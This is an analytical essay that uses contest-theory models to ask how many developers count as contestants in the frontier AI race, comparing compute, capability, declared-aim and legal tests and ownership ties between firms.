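# Counting the contestants in the frontier AI race

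## How the number of contestants enters a contest model

The frontier AI race is the rivalry among a few companies, and among the governments behind some of them, to build the most capable AI first. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Some developers publish open weights, meaning anyone can download a model's learned parameters and run it. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, usually as a cheaper way to catch up.

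Economists analyse rivalries like this one as contests, which are games where players spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) names warfare and competition in research and development among the standard examples. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly close to a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first to reach certain key capabilities gets a disproportionate share of the rewards.

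The prize, V, is the value of winning minus the value of losing. A company that would earn $100 billion as the winner and $30 billion as the runner-up is competing for $70 billion. Effort is whatever a contestant spends to win (chips, electricity, salaries), measured in the same unit as the prize.

A contestant's effort depends on how many others it faces, so the number of contestants, n, appears in nearly every result in contest theory. But n is an input, which whoever applies the theory has to supply, and for AI the number is far from obvious. A developer and the company that funds it could count as one contestant or two, and a developer a year behind the leader might not count at all.

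### Equal contestants

In the simplest model, the lottery contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, just as someone holding three of the ten tickets in a raffle has a 30% chance of winning.

Suppose contestant i spends xᵢ and everyone together spends X. Its expected profit is V·xᵢ/X − xᵢ. One more dollar of effort raises its chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X², and the contestant goes on spending until that extra chance is worth exactly the dollar:

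V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1

If all n contestants are alike, each spends the same amount x, so total spending X is nx. Substituting this and solving for x gives spending of V(n − 1)/n² per contestant and V(n − 1)/n in total. Each wins with probability 1/n, so each has an expected profit of V/n².

| Contestants (n) | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.5V | 0.25V |
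| 5 | 0.16V | 0.8V | 0.04V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.9V | 0.01V |

The effect of adding rivals depends on whether effort is measured in total or per contestant. Going from two contestants to five raises total effort by 60% but lowers each contestant's effort by 36%. The total is the relevant figure for someone worried about overall spending on AI capabilities, and the individual figure for someone worried about how hard a single company drives itself.

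A miscount also changes the model's prediction much more when there are few contestants. Counting two contestants when there are three lowers predicted total spending from 0.67V to 0.5V, while counting nine when there are ten lowers it by about one percent. Most counts find few contestants in frontier AI, which is a good part of the reason to count them carefully.

A short list of contestants can be a misleading sign of a mild race, because a large entry cost may be what keeps the list short. Cornes and Hartley (2002) argue in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that such a cost belongs in the total spending. Suppose each contestant pays 0.04V to enter. With n contestants, each expects a profit of V/n² before the entry cost, so contestants keep joining until there are five and each just breaks even. They spend 0.8V competing and 0.2V on entry, which uses up the whole prize.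 If entry costs 0.25V, only two join, but they also spend the whole prize, half of it on entry. The cost of a data centre big enough for frontier training looks a lot like such an entry cost.

### When the highest effort wins for certain

In an all-pay auction, the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays. No fixed level of spending is stable, because a rival could beat it by spending slightly more, so contestants randomise how much they spend. Hillman and Samet (1987) worked out the equilibrium for equal contestants in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. With two contestants, each is equally likely to spend any amount between nothing and V, the value of the prize. With n contestants, each spends V/n on average, so total spending averages V.

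In this model, if there are at least two contestants, their combined spending averages V, the value of the prize, regardless of n. This holds even if some potential contestants sit out, as long as at least two compete.

The lottery contest and the all-pay auction belong to one family, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. These contests raise each contestant's effort to a power r before computing the shares, and a higher r makes a lead in effort more decisive. The lottery contest has r = 1, and *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* identifies the all-pay auction with an infinite r. In between, the formulas in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) imply that equal contestants spend r times the lottery amount until r is high enough to bring their profits to zero. That happens at r = 2 for two contestants and at r = 1.25 for five. From r = 2 upwards, the contestants'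 total spending equals the prize, however many there are.

How much the count matters therefore depends on whether a small lead in AI would be decisive. If a lead of a few weeks would decide the race, the race is near the auction end, and it matters little whether there are four contestants or seven. If customers can switch to a later and better model, the race is nearer the lottery end, and the count matters more.

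### Unequal contestants

Real developers are not alike. One may need two dollars of chips and staff to get what a rival gets for one. To put this into the lottery contest, let contestant i pay a unit cost cᵢ for each unit of effort, so that its bill is cᵢxᵢ, and write sᵢ for its chance of winning, xᵢ/X. The stopping condition becomes

V(1 − sᵢ)/X = cᵢ

Multiply both sides by xᵢ, and the bill turns out to be cᵢxᵢ = V·sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). The chances of winning add up to one, so adding up the bills gives total spending of

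V(1 − Σsᵢ²)

Cornes and Hartley get the same result using a "share function", which gives each contestant's chance of winning for a given total effort.

The effective number of contestants, N*, is one divided by the sum of squared shares, 1/Σsᵢ². It is the number of equal contestants that would give the same concentration as the actual shares. Total spending is V(N* − 1)/N*, which is the formula for equal contestants with N* in place of n. A head count therefore gives the right total only if the contestants are equal.

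If one of two contestants has unit costs three times the other's, the higher-cost contestant has a 25% chance of winning and the lower-cost one has a 75% chance. The squares of these chances sum to 0.625, so the effective number of contestants is 1.6. Total spending is 0.375V, whereas using a head count of two would give 0.5V.

In this example, both contestants spend the same amount, 0.1875V, but the one with lower costs gets three times as much for its money. (Two contestants always spend equal amounts in this model, because their shares sum to 1, which makes s(1 − s) the same for both.) An analyst who calculated shares from the two budgets would get 50% each and an effective number of 2, and would overpredict total spending by a third. The shares in the formula are chances of winning, so anyone who computes an effective number from real data needs a better stand-in for those chances than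 money spent.

If a third contestant joins with the same high costs as the weaker one, the leader's chance of winning falls to 71%, and the other two have 14% each. The effective number of contestants rises to 1.8 and total spending to 0.45V. The leader spends more than before (0.204V against 0.1875V) because its position is less secure, while the original follower cuts back to 0.122V. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) proves that, when contestants value the prize differently, an added player raises total spending and lowers each existing contestant's chance of winning, but any one of them may spend more or less. So the result for equal contestants, that each spends less as n grows, does not hold in a race with a clear leader.

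Some parties will spend nothing. Two equal leaders with unit costs of 1 together spend 0.5V, so a third party gains from spending its first dollar only if its unit costs are below 2. Against four equal leaders, the cut-off drops to 1.33. A developer with unit costs of 1.5 would therefore spend against two leaders but not against four. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) states the general rule in terms of unequal prize values and notes that at least two contestants always stay active.

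The formula V(1 − Σsᵢ²) assumes that everyone competes for the same V. If winning is worth far more to one contestant than to another, each contestant's spending has to be calculated from its own V, and the effective number alone no longer determines total spending.

### What published models of the AI race do with n

The formulas so far treat effort as money. Models of the AI race add a catastrophe that would hit every contestant, and they count skimping on safety as part of effort because it can put a developer ahead. With these additions, the predicted effect of an extra contestant is no longer the same across models.

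*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents one of the first contest models of the AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A parameter e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

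When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster for n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both at 1, the probability rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. If every team knows every team's capability, it rises from 67% to 83%.

More teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five still raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With µ = 5, so that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

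*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more contestants make the race more dangerous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of "doom" given that AGI arrives.

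The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm. Above it, the expected payoff is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so staying out gives no protection and the firm may as well try to win. This fits the definition of the prize, V, as the value of winning compared with losing, which can be large even when both outcomes are bad.

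*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the newest model, in which each new lab brings its own compute instead of sharing a fixed pool. In an illustrative calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each lab bears only its share of the danger that its speed adds, and each additional lab is one more rival to take the prize from. The inputs are scenario assumptions, which Gan does not present as estimates of real risk, so the direction of the change deserves more attention than the percentages.

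Even the direction of the effect depends on how hazard is assigned to labs. In those figures Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given speed, so each of N labs contributes one Nth of it. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of hazard, the contest pushes each lab hardest when there are three labs, and less when there are more, so an individual lab may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more sources of danger.

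Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the number of contestants from their model instead of assuming it. A team's chance of success depends on its spending, its rivals' spending and the difficulty of the research. Teams maximise their chance of winning subject to breaking even. Each has a competition coefficient, a/c − b, where a is the best success probability its technology allows, c its unit cost and b the difficulty it faces. In equilibrium, only the team or teams with the highest coefficient invest, and the others stay out. Total investment is the same whether one team has the highest coefficient or several tie and split it.

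In an invented example, two teams both have c = 2 and b = 0.1, with a = 0.8 for the stronger and 0.6 for the weaker. Their coefficients are 0.3 and 0.2. If the stronger team aims for the best chance of winning, it invests 0.3, and the weaker one does not enter because it cannot break even. If the stronger team aims for profit, it invests less, its rival enters, and the two settle at 0.075 and 0.125. Total investment is then a third lower with two contestants than with one, but the second contestant is a result of the stronger team's lower investment, not the cause of it.

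Naudé and Dimitri put the number of serious teams at "no more than half a dozen or so". They based this partly on US patent applications in machine learning, where the dominant applicants, Amazon, IBM and Google, did not include OpenAI.

### Why two can be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) gets the opposite sign because its set-up is different. Polborn and two co-authors also wrote the NBER paper with the fixed pool.

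In this model, N players each choose how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger. If no catastrophe occurs, a Tullock contest decides the winner, with an exponent α that sets how strongly the odds favor the stronger technology. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. Anyone more careful than that player gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium everyone chooses the same level of restriction. The player most willing to take risks determines that level.

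Let π be the value of winning to that most reckless player, relative to the loss from catastrophe. The pull towards risk is then

απ(N − 1)/(N(N + π))

Players stop loosening their restrictions when this pull no longer exceeds the percentage fall in the chance of survival that a further one percent of loosening would cause. For π = 0.1 and α = 1, two players is the worst case, with a pull of 0.024 compared with 0.016 for five. At π = 1, two and three players tie at 0.167. For larger π, the pull peaks with more players, such as three at π = 3. Polborn considers values of π above 1 implausible, since they describe someone who would accept an even gamble between the prize and the end of everything.

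The number of players affects the risk much less than α, which measures how decisive a lead is. In a worked example where risk rises linearly with looseness, the probability of catastrophe at π = 0.1 and α = 1 is 2.3% for two players and 1.5% for five. At α = 30, it is 42% for two players and 32% for five.

The signs differ because the number of contestants affects the gain and the expected harm from cutting a small corner differently in the two models. In the no-information case of Armstrong and colleagues, cutting the corner raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, but its carelessness does damage only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/n. More teams therefore reduce the expected harm without changing the gain. In Polborn's model, roughly the reverse is true. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², the same fraction that governs each contestant's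 spending in the lottery contest, which falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. The expected harm hardly shrinks, because the least careful player triggers the catastrophe whether or not it would have won, and dying is just as bad for a player however many others there are.

The choice of contest model for AI depends on where one thinks the danger comes from. If the first very powerful system decides the outcome and the other projects stop, only the winner's safety matters, and adding teams seems to increase the danger. If any one of several powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer matters most, and there is a stronger case that two is the worst number of contestants.

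The comparison is a weaker argument for welcoming new developers than it looks. It keeps the most reckless player's π fixed as N grows. If a third player with π = 0.2 joins two players with π = 0.1, the pull rises from 0.024 to 0.042. The comparison also concerns only the safest equilibrium available, and everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too. Finally, the only direct drawback of restraint in the model is a lower chance of winning, whereas real developers must spend money on chips and salaries to go faster.

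Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's pool of resources fixed, so whether their result applies to a real newcomer depends on where its compute came from. The result applies if the newcomer took chips and researchers from the incumbents. If it arrived with new money, it increased both the number of contestants and the size of the pool.

### Who counts

None of these models can determine whether a particular company or government belongs in n, but their formulas imply four conditions that a party must meet for the arithmetic to hold.

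1. It chooses its own effort. Each contestant in the derivation makes a separate spending decision, and an owner who sets two budgets has no reason to bid one against the other.
2. It gains if it wins. Effort in the lottery contest is proportional to V, so a party with nothing to gain from winning spends nothing.
3. It has a real chance of winning. A party whose costs put it past the cut-off does best by spending nothing, and its share of zero adds nothing to the effective number.
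4. Its rivals react to it. Contestants affect one another only through the total effort that each expects to face, so a party that the others ignore does not change what they spend.

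## What makes a developer frontier-capable

A real chance of winning is the hardest of the four conditions to check because nobody can observe it directly. Analysts instead use proxies that should track it, such as the size of a developer's training runs, and their lists differ depending on the proxy. Some use no fixed rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and their developers, keeps a database of leading AI companies with "no formal criteria for selection". It prioritises companies that are near the frontier or commercially important, and it has not yet covered Alibaba because there is too little data.

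Five tests could replace that kind of judgement:

| Test | What it measures | A typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | What a developer says it is trying to build | It says it is working towards AGI |
| Absolute compute | The size of its largest training run | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Relative compute | The size of that run next to the largest anywhere | At least 10% of the largest |
| Capability | How well its best model performs | No more than six months behind the best model |
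| Legal definition | Whether a law's duties apply to it | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue |

### Declared aim

The earliest counts relied on developers' own claims to be working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) searched for every active AGI project and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

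Nearly all of that apparent 60% growth came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their wider search to 2017, they found 70 projects for that year, so the like-for-like increase was two projects.

A project qualified if it described itself as an AGI project, or if it was trying to build something that people would consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also needed visible activity in the previous three years, so a project that disbanded in 2019 still counted for 2020. Projects that only did deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, had to say explicitly that they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many such projects to survey individually and they would have dominated the results.

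This last rule excluded Google Brain as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". Its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design nearly all large language models use, and Google later merged the lab with DeepMind, which was on the list. Two of the four largest projects that qualified, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic brain-research projects in Lausanne.

In the lottery contest with n = 72, total spending is 0.99V and each contestant spends 1.4% of the prize. This describes the field in 2020 poorly, because the largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

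One advantage of using declared aim is that it can identify a well-funded laboratory before it has released anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion within months, but as of early August 2026 Epoch AI's table of model scores included none of its models. Thinking Machines, another young laboratory, first appears in the table in July 2026, with a model less than a year behind the leader. It must have been spending on chips and researchers for some time before that, which a test based only on released models would have missed.

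Anyone can claim to be working on AGI, so a survey of stated aims also has to look for other evidence. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and they listed these separately.

### Absolute training compute

Training compute is harder to fake, but many developers no longer publish it. Epoch AI estimates it in one of three ways, depending on what the developer has disclosed.

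Training compute is easiest to estimate when the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure on Epoch's list.

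Another method estimates training compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. At 16-bit precision, each chip can do at most 990 trillion operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that, the run comes to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The percentage is usually a guess. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes anything from 20% to 60%, which would put the same run between 1.7 and 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

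When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median of those estimates.

Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so the method would have wrongly placed the model above a 10²⁵ threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method will tend to overestimate the compute of efficient developers, because they get good scores from little compute. A compute test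 that relies on these estimates is therefore in effect a capability test with added error.

By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It thought another 22 fell below that threshold but could not rule them out. The 33 models came from only 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them.

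A fixed compute threshold admits more developers every year because the largest training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a run the size of today's largest will use about a twentieth of the compute of the largest run in two years, and about a ninetieth in three. Meanwhile, the hardware for a run of that size gets cheaper, so more developers can afford one.

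Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10²⁶ (both ranges are 90% intervals). They project the world's total AI compute, assume that 30% to 40% of it goes to training models for release, and divide that share between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

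The share of a year's training compute that goes into the single largest run limits n, the number of frontier-capable developers. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it is 5%, as many as twenty can. The forecast assumes the share is somewhere in this range.

In a similar projection, Epoch AI estimated that about 30 models would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528.

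These forecasts count AI models, but modeling the contest requires a count of developers. The mid-2025 list had 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's median would mean 60 developers above 10²⁵ at the end of 2028. The real number will probably be lower, since the leading developers keep adding models. Most developers above that threshold will still be far from the frontier.

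### Compute relative to the largest run

The obvious fix is to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, their medians imply 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

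On the mid-2025 list, the largest training run was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five of the twelve developers had a model trained with at least a tenth of that compute: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. That group is much closer to most people's idea of who was in the race.

But the result depends heavily on one model, Grok-3. Without it, the largest estimate on the list would be 1.5 × 10²⁶, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu would also pass. One company's decision to train a very large model therefore cut the count from nine to five, although the other developers' models had not become worse. In a lottery contest between equals, this drop lowers total spending from 0.89V to 0.8V and raises each contestant's spending from 0.10V to 0.16V.

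The factor of ten is also arbitrary. With a factor of about three (half an order of magnitude), which Kumar and Manning also consider, only xAI and Anthropic would pass. Anthropic would barely pass, based on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. OpenAI would not count as a frontier developer, which is implausible for mid-2025.

### Capability within a stated lag

A capability test measures how good a developer's best model is, regardless of what the developer spent. This requires a common scale, because developers report results on different benchmarks and older benchmarks become too easy to show which models are best.

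The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the approach, which resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

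1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on it, and one with an ECI of 143 should score 38%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, the same two models should score 59% and 45%.

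To turn a gap in points into months, one needs the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven points correspond to six months. In early August 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the gaps to it were as follows:

| Developer | Best ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 |
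| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| Google | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 154.4 | 7.0 |
| Meta | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | 153.9 | 7.4 |
| Zhipu | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | 147.8 | 12.6 |

The number of contestants, and with it the lottery contest's prediction for equal contestants, depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Developers | All spend together | Each spends |
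|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 0.5V | 0.25V |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.75V | 0.19V |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.9V | 0.09V |

The choice among these cut-offs should depend on how long a lead has to last before it decides the race, since nothing in the data shows that one of them is correct. If three months are enough, a developer seven months behind has little chance of winning, but if customers or governments can wait a year for a better model, that developer is still in contention.

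The six-month cut-off excludes Google, which is a strange result given the company's resources. Google's best score in the table belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI first passed the same level in December 2025. The frontier then advanced while Google released nothing better. Google therefore passes a three-month test if lag is measured at a model's release, but fails a six-month test if lag is measured up to the present. For a contest model, measuring at release usually makes more sense for a company that is still spending heavily, since a gap between releases does not mean that it has dropped out.

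The scores are also uncertain. The 90% intervals for Moonshot, Alibaba and Google all include the six-month cut-off of 155.5, so any of the three could be on the other side of it.

A jump at the top can shrink the count overnight. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index, gives a top score of 174 in November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about ten months of progress at the usual rate, five months after Claude Fable 5. With the leader at 174, the twelve-month cut-off becomes 160, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 160 by early August. (The comparison is rough, because Epoch refits the whole index as data come in and older scores can shift by a few points.)

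Some developers have no score to compare. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% for a score, and ByteDance, which was on the compute list, is not in the table. Epoch also warns that developers can tune their models to benchmarks, and that those who publish open weights may do so more aggressively. That would make Moonshot and others look closer to the frontier than they are.

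### Legal definitions

Lawmakers have mostly used absolute compute thresholds, because a developer can work out in advance whether it will cross them. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

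California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its strictest duties for those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, instead used $100 million of spending on compute as its second threshold, but later amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

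Epoch's mid-2025 list gives a rough count of the developers each compute threshold would have covered. Twelve were above the EU's threshold, although Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example. They also note that the EU AI Act may cover companies that modify someone else's model, which would raise the count.

Only xAI and Anthropic had a model estimated above 10²⁶. OpenAI's highest estimated model was GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and an error of the typical size would be enough to put it over the threshold too. On the same data, the European threshold covers up to twelve developers and the American one about two or three.

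SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, so a company with no customers could raise billions of dollars, train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and still avoid them. The threshold may be a reasonable way to spare small businesses, but the developers above it are not a complete list of contestants, because investors can fund a frontier developer before it has any revenue.

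### DeepSeek and Aramco

The tests give the most conflicting results for developers whose compute and capability don't match. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but none from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights.

DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, so it passes the test of declared aim. It fails both compute tests. It reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The formula for parameters and data gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the EU's threshold and less than 1% of Grok-3's compute. But the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, has an ECI score of 142.0. The best model at the end of June, OpenAI's o3-pro, has 147.5, which puts DeepSeek less than five months behind.

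Aramco's model, Metabrain, was trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just above the threshold and about 2% of the compute used for Grok-3. Epoch AI has no capability score for the model. Aramco presented it as a tool for its own business, not as a step towards AGI.

| Test (mid-2025) | DeepSeek | Aramco |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Passes | Fails |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Fails | Passes |
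| At least 10% of the largest run | Fails | Fails |
| Within six months on the ECI | Passes | No score |
| EU compute line | Fails | Passes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| SB 53 compute line | Fails | Fails |

The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, so the threshold alone does not determine DeepSeek's status.

The relative compute test excludes Aramco, but it also excludes DeepSeek and admits a developer that was further behind. At the end of June 2025, five developers passed the 10% compute test and five were within six months on the ECI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI passed both tests, but Meta passed only on compute and DeepSeek only on capability, a difference that the equal totals hide. Meta qualified through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, while its best model with an ECI score was just over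 twelve months behind.

### Which conditions the tests approximate

A developer's stated aim of building AGI is weak evidence that it wants the prize, which bears on condition 2, gaining from a win. A developer may state this aim just to attract investors, or may build AGI without saying so.

Crossing an absolute compute threshold shows that a developer once paid something like the entry cost in Cornes and Hartley's model. If the threshold is close to the largest training runs of the day, crossing it is also a fair sign of condition 3, a real chance of winning. A few years later, crossing the same threshold mostly shows that the developer could afford what used to be a large training run.

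Relative compute compares one developer's effort with another's. But shares of compute, like shares of spending, are a poor measure of developers' chances of winning when one developer gets more out of each operation, as DeepSeek did compared with Meta in mid-2025.

Capability most closely matches condition 3, because a score reflects both how much a developer spent and how well it used the money. It is also some evidence for condition 4, since rivals can see a strong new model and respond to it. It is little help in assessing a laboratory that has money and talent but no released model, so a count has to assess such laboratories by their declared aims and funding. I would not treat every newly funded laboratory as a contestant on that basis, but leaving all of them out would mean assuming that rivals ignore them until their first release.

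Lawmakers write legal definitions to cover models that might be dangerous and companies that can afford to comply, not to test for any of the four conditions. SB 53 does touch on condition 1, choosing one's own effort, by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. The other tests treat each developer as a separate decision-maker, regardless of who owns it or pays for its chips.

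## Counting firms when they own, fund and supply one another

Most counts of the race treat each firm as one contestant, which is a sensible default for a contest model. OpenAI's managers decide how much to spend on the next training run and when to release the result, and the company keeps the profit. A research team inside OpenAI can't set its own budget, and an outside investor can't choose the release date.

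When companies own one another, "firm" can mean a legal person (any company that can sign contracts), a laboratory (the people who build the models), a parent company, or a controlling owner with most of the votes. For example, Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds Gemini. Its parent company is Alphabet, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

Condition 1 requires a contestant to choose its own effort, so the contestant is whichever company sets the budget. For Gemini, that is DeepMind's parent, which decides how many chips DeepMind gets. Only some of the parent's chips count as effort in the race. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which also serves Anthropic, and part of the rest goes to uses such as recommender systems. If one person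 controls two developers, they count as one contestant.

### When a contestant appears or disappears

Anthropic became a contestant by splitting from OpenAI. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers started their own company in 2021 because they worried that OpenAI would not develop AI safely. From then on they chose their own budget (condition 1) and stood to gain from their own success (condition 2). It is less clear when they had a real chance of winning and when rivals began to react. They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars but did not launch Claude until early 2023, so a count for 2022 could reasonably include or exclude Anthropic.

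The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 did not change the number of contestants. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and already controlled both budgets, so condition 1 had never fully held for either laboratory alone. The merger did affect condition 3, a real chance of winning, because the two laboratories had been training large language models separately and pooling their chips and staff to build Gemini probably improved Google's chances. In the model, Google's unit cost falls and n stays the same.

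In March 2024, Microsoft took Inflection, a young AI developer, out of the race without buying it. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid to license its models. Inflection still exists, sets its own budget and would gain from winning, but it lost its realistic chance of winning when the researchers left, and rivals no longer had much reason to react to it. Counting legal entities doesn't capture this change. Nor does a compute test, because a model Inflection had trained before the staff left kept it among the twelve developers on Epoch's mid-2025 list.

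In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology together amounted to a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The CMA cleared the merger because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

xAI's merger with SpaceX in February 2026 did not change the number of contestants, because Elon Musk already led both companies and SpaceX had no frontier laboratory of its own. The merger gave xAI access to more money, which helps with condition 3. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June. But SpaceX, as the parent company, now makes the decisions in condition 1, and it has to divide its money among rockets, satellites and xAI's model, Grok.

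### Who holds shares in whom

Most ties between developers fall well short of a merger. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* cites the company's amended prospectus of November 2026 for the two largest outside stakes in Anthropic. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) covers a quarterly filing in which Microsoft reported its stake in OpenAI.

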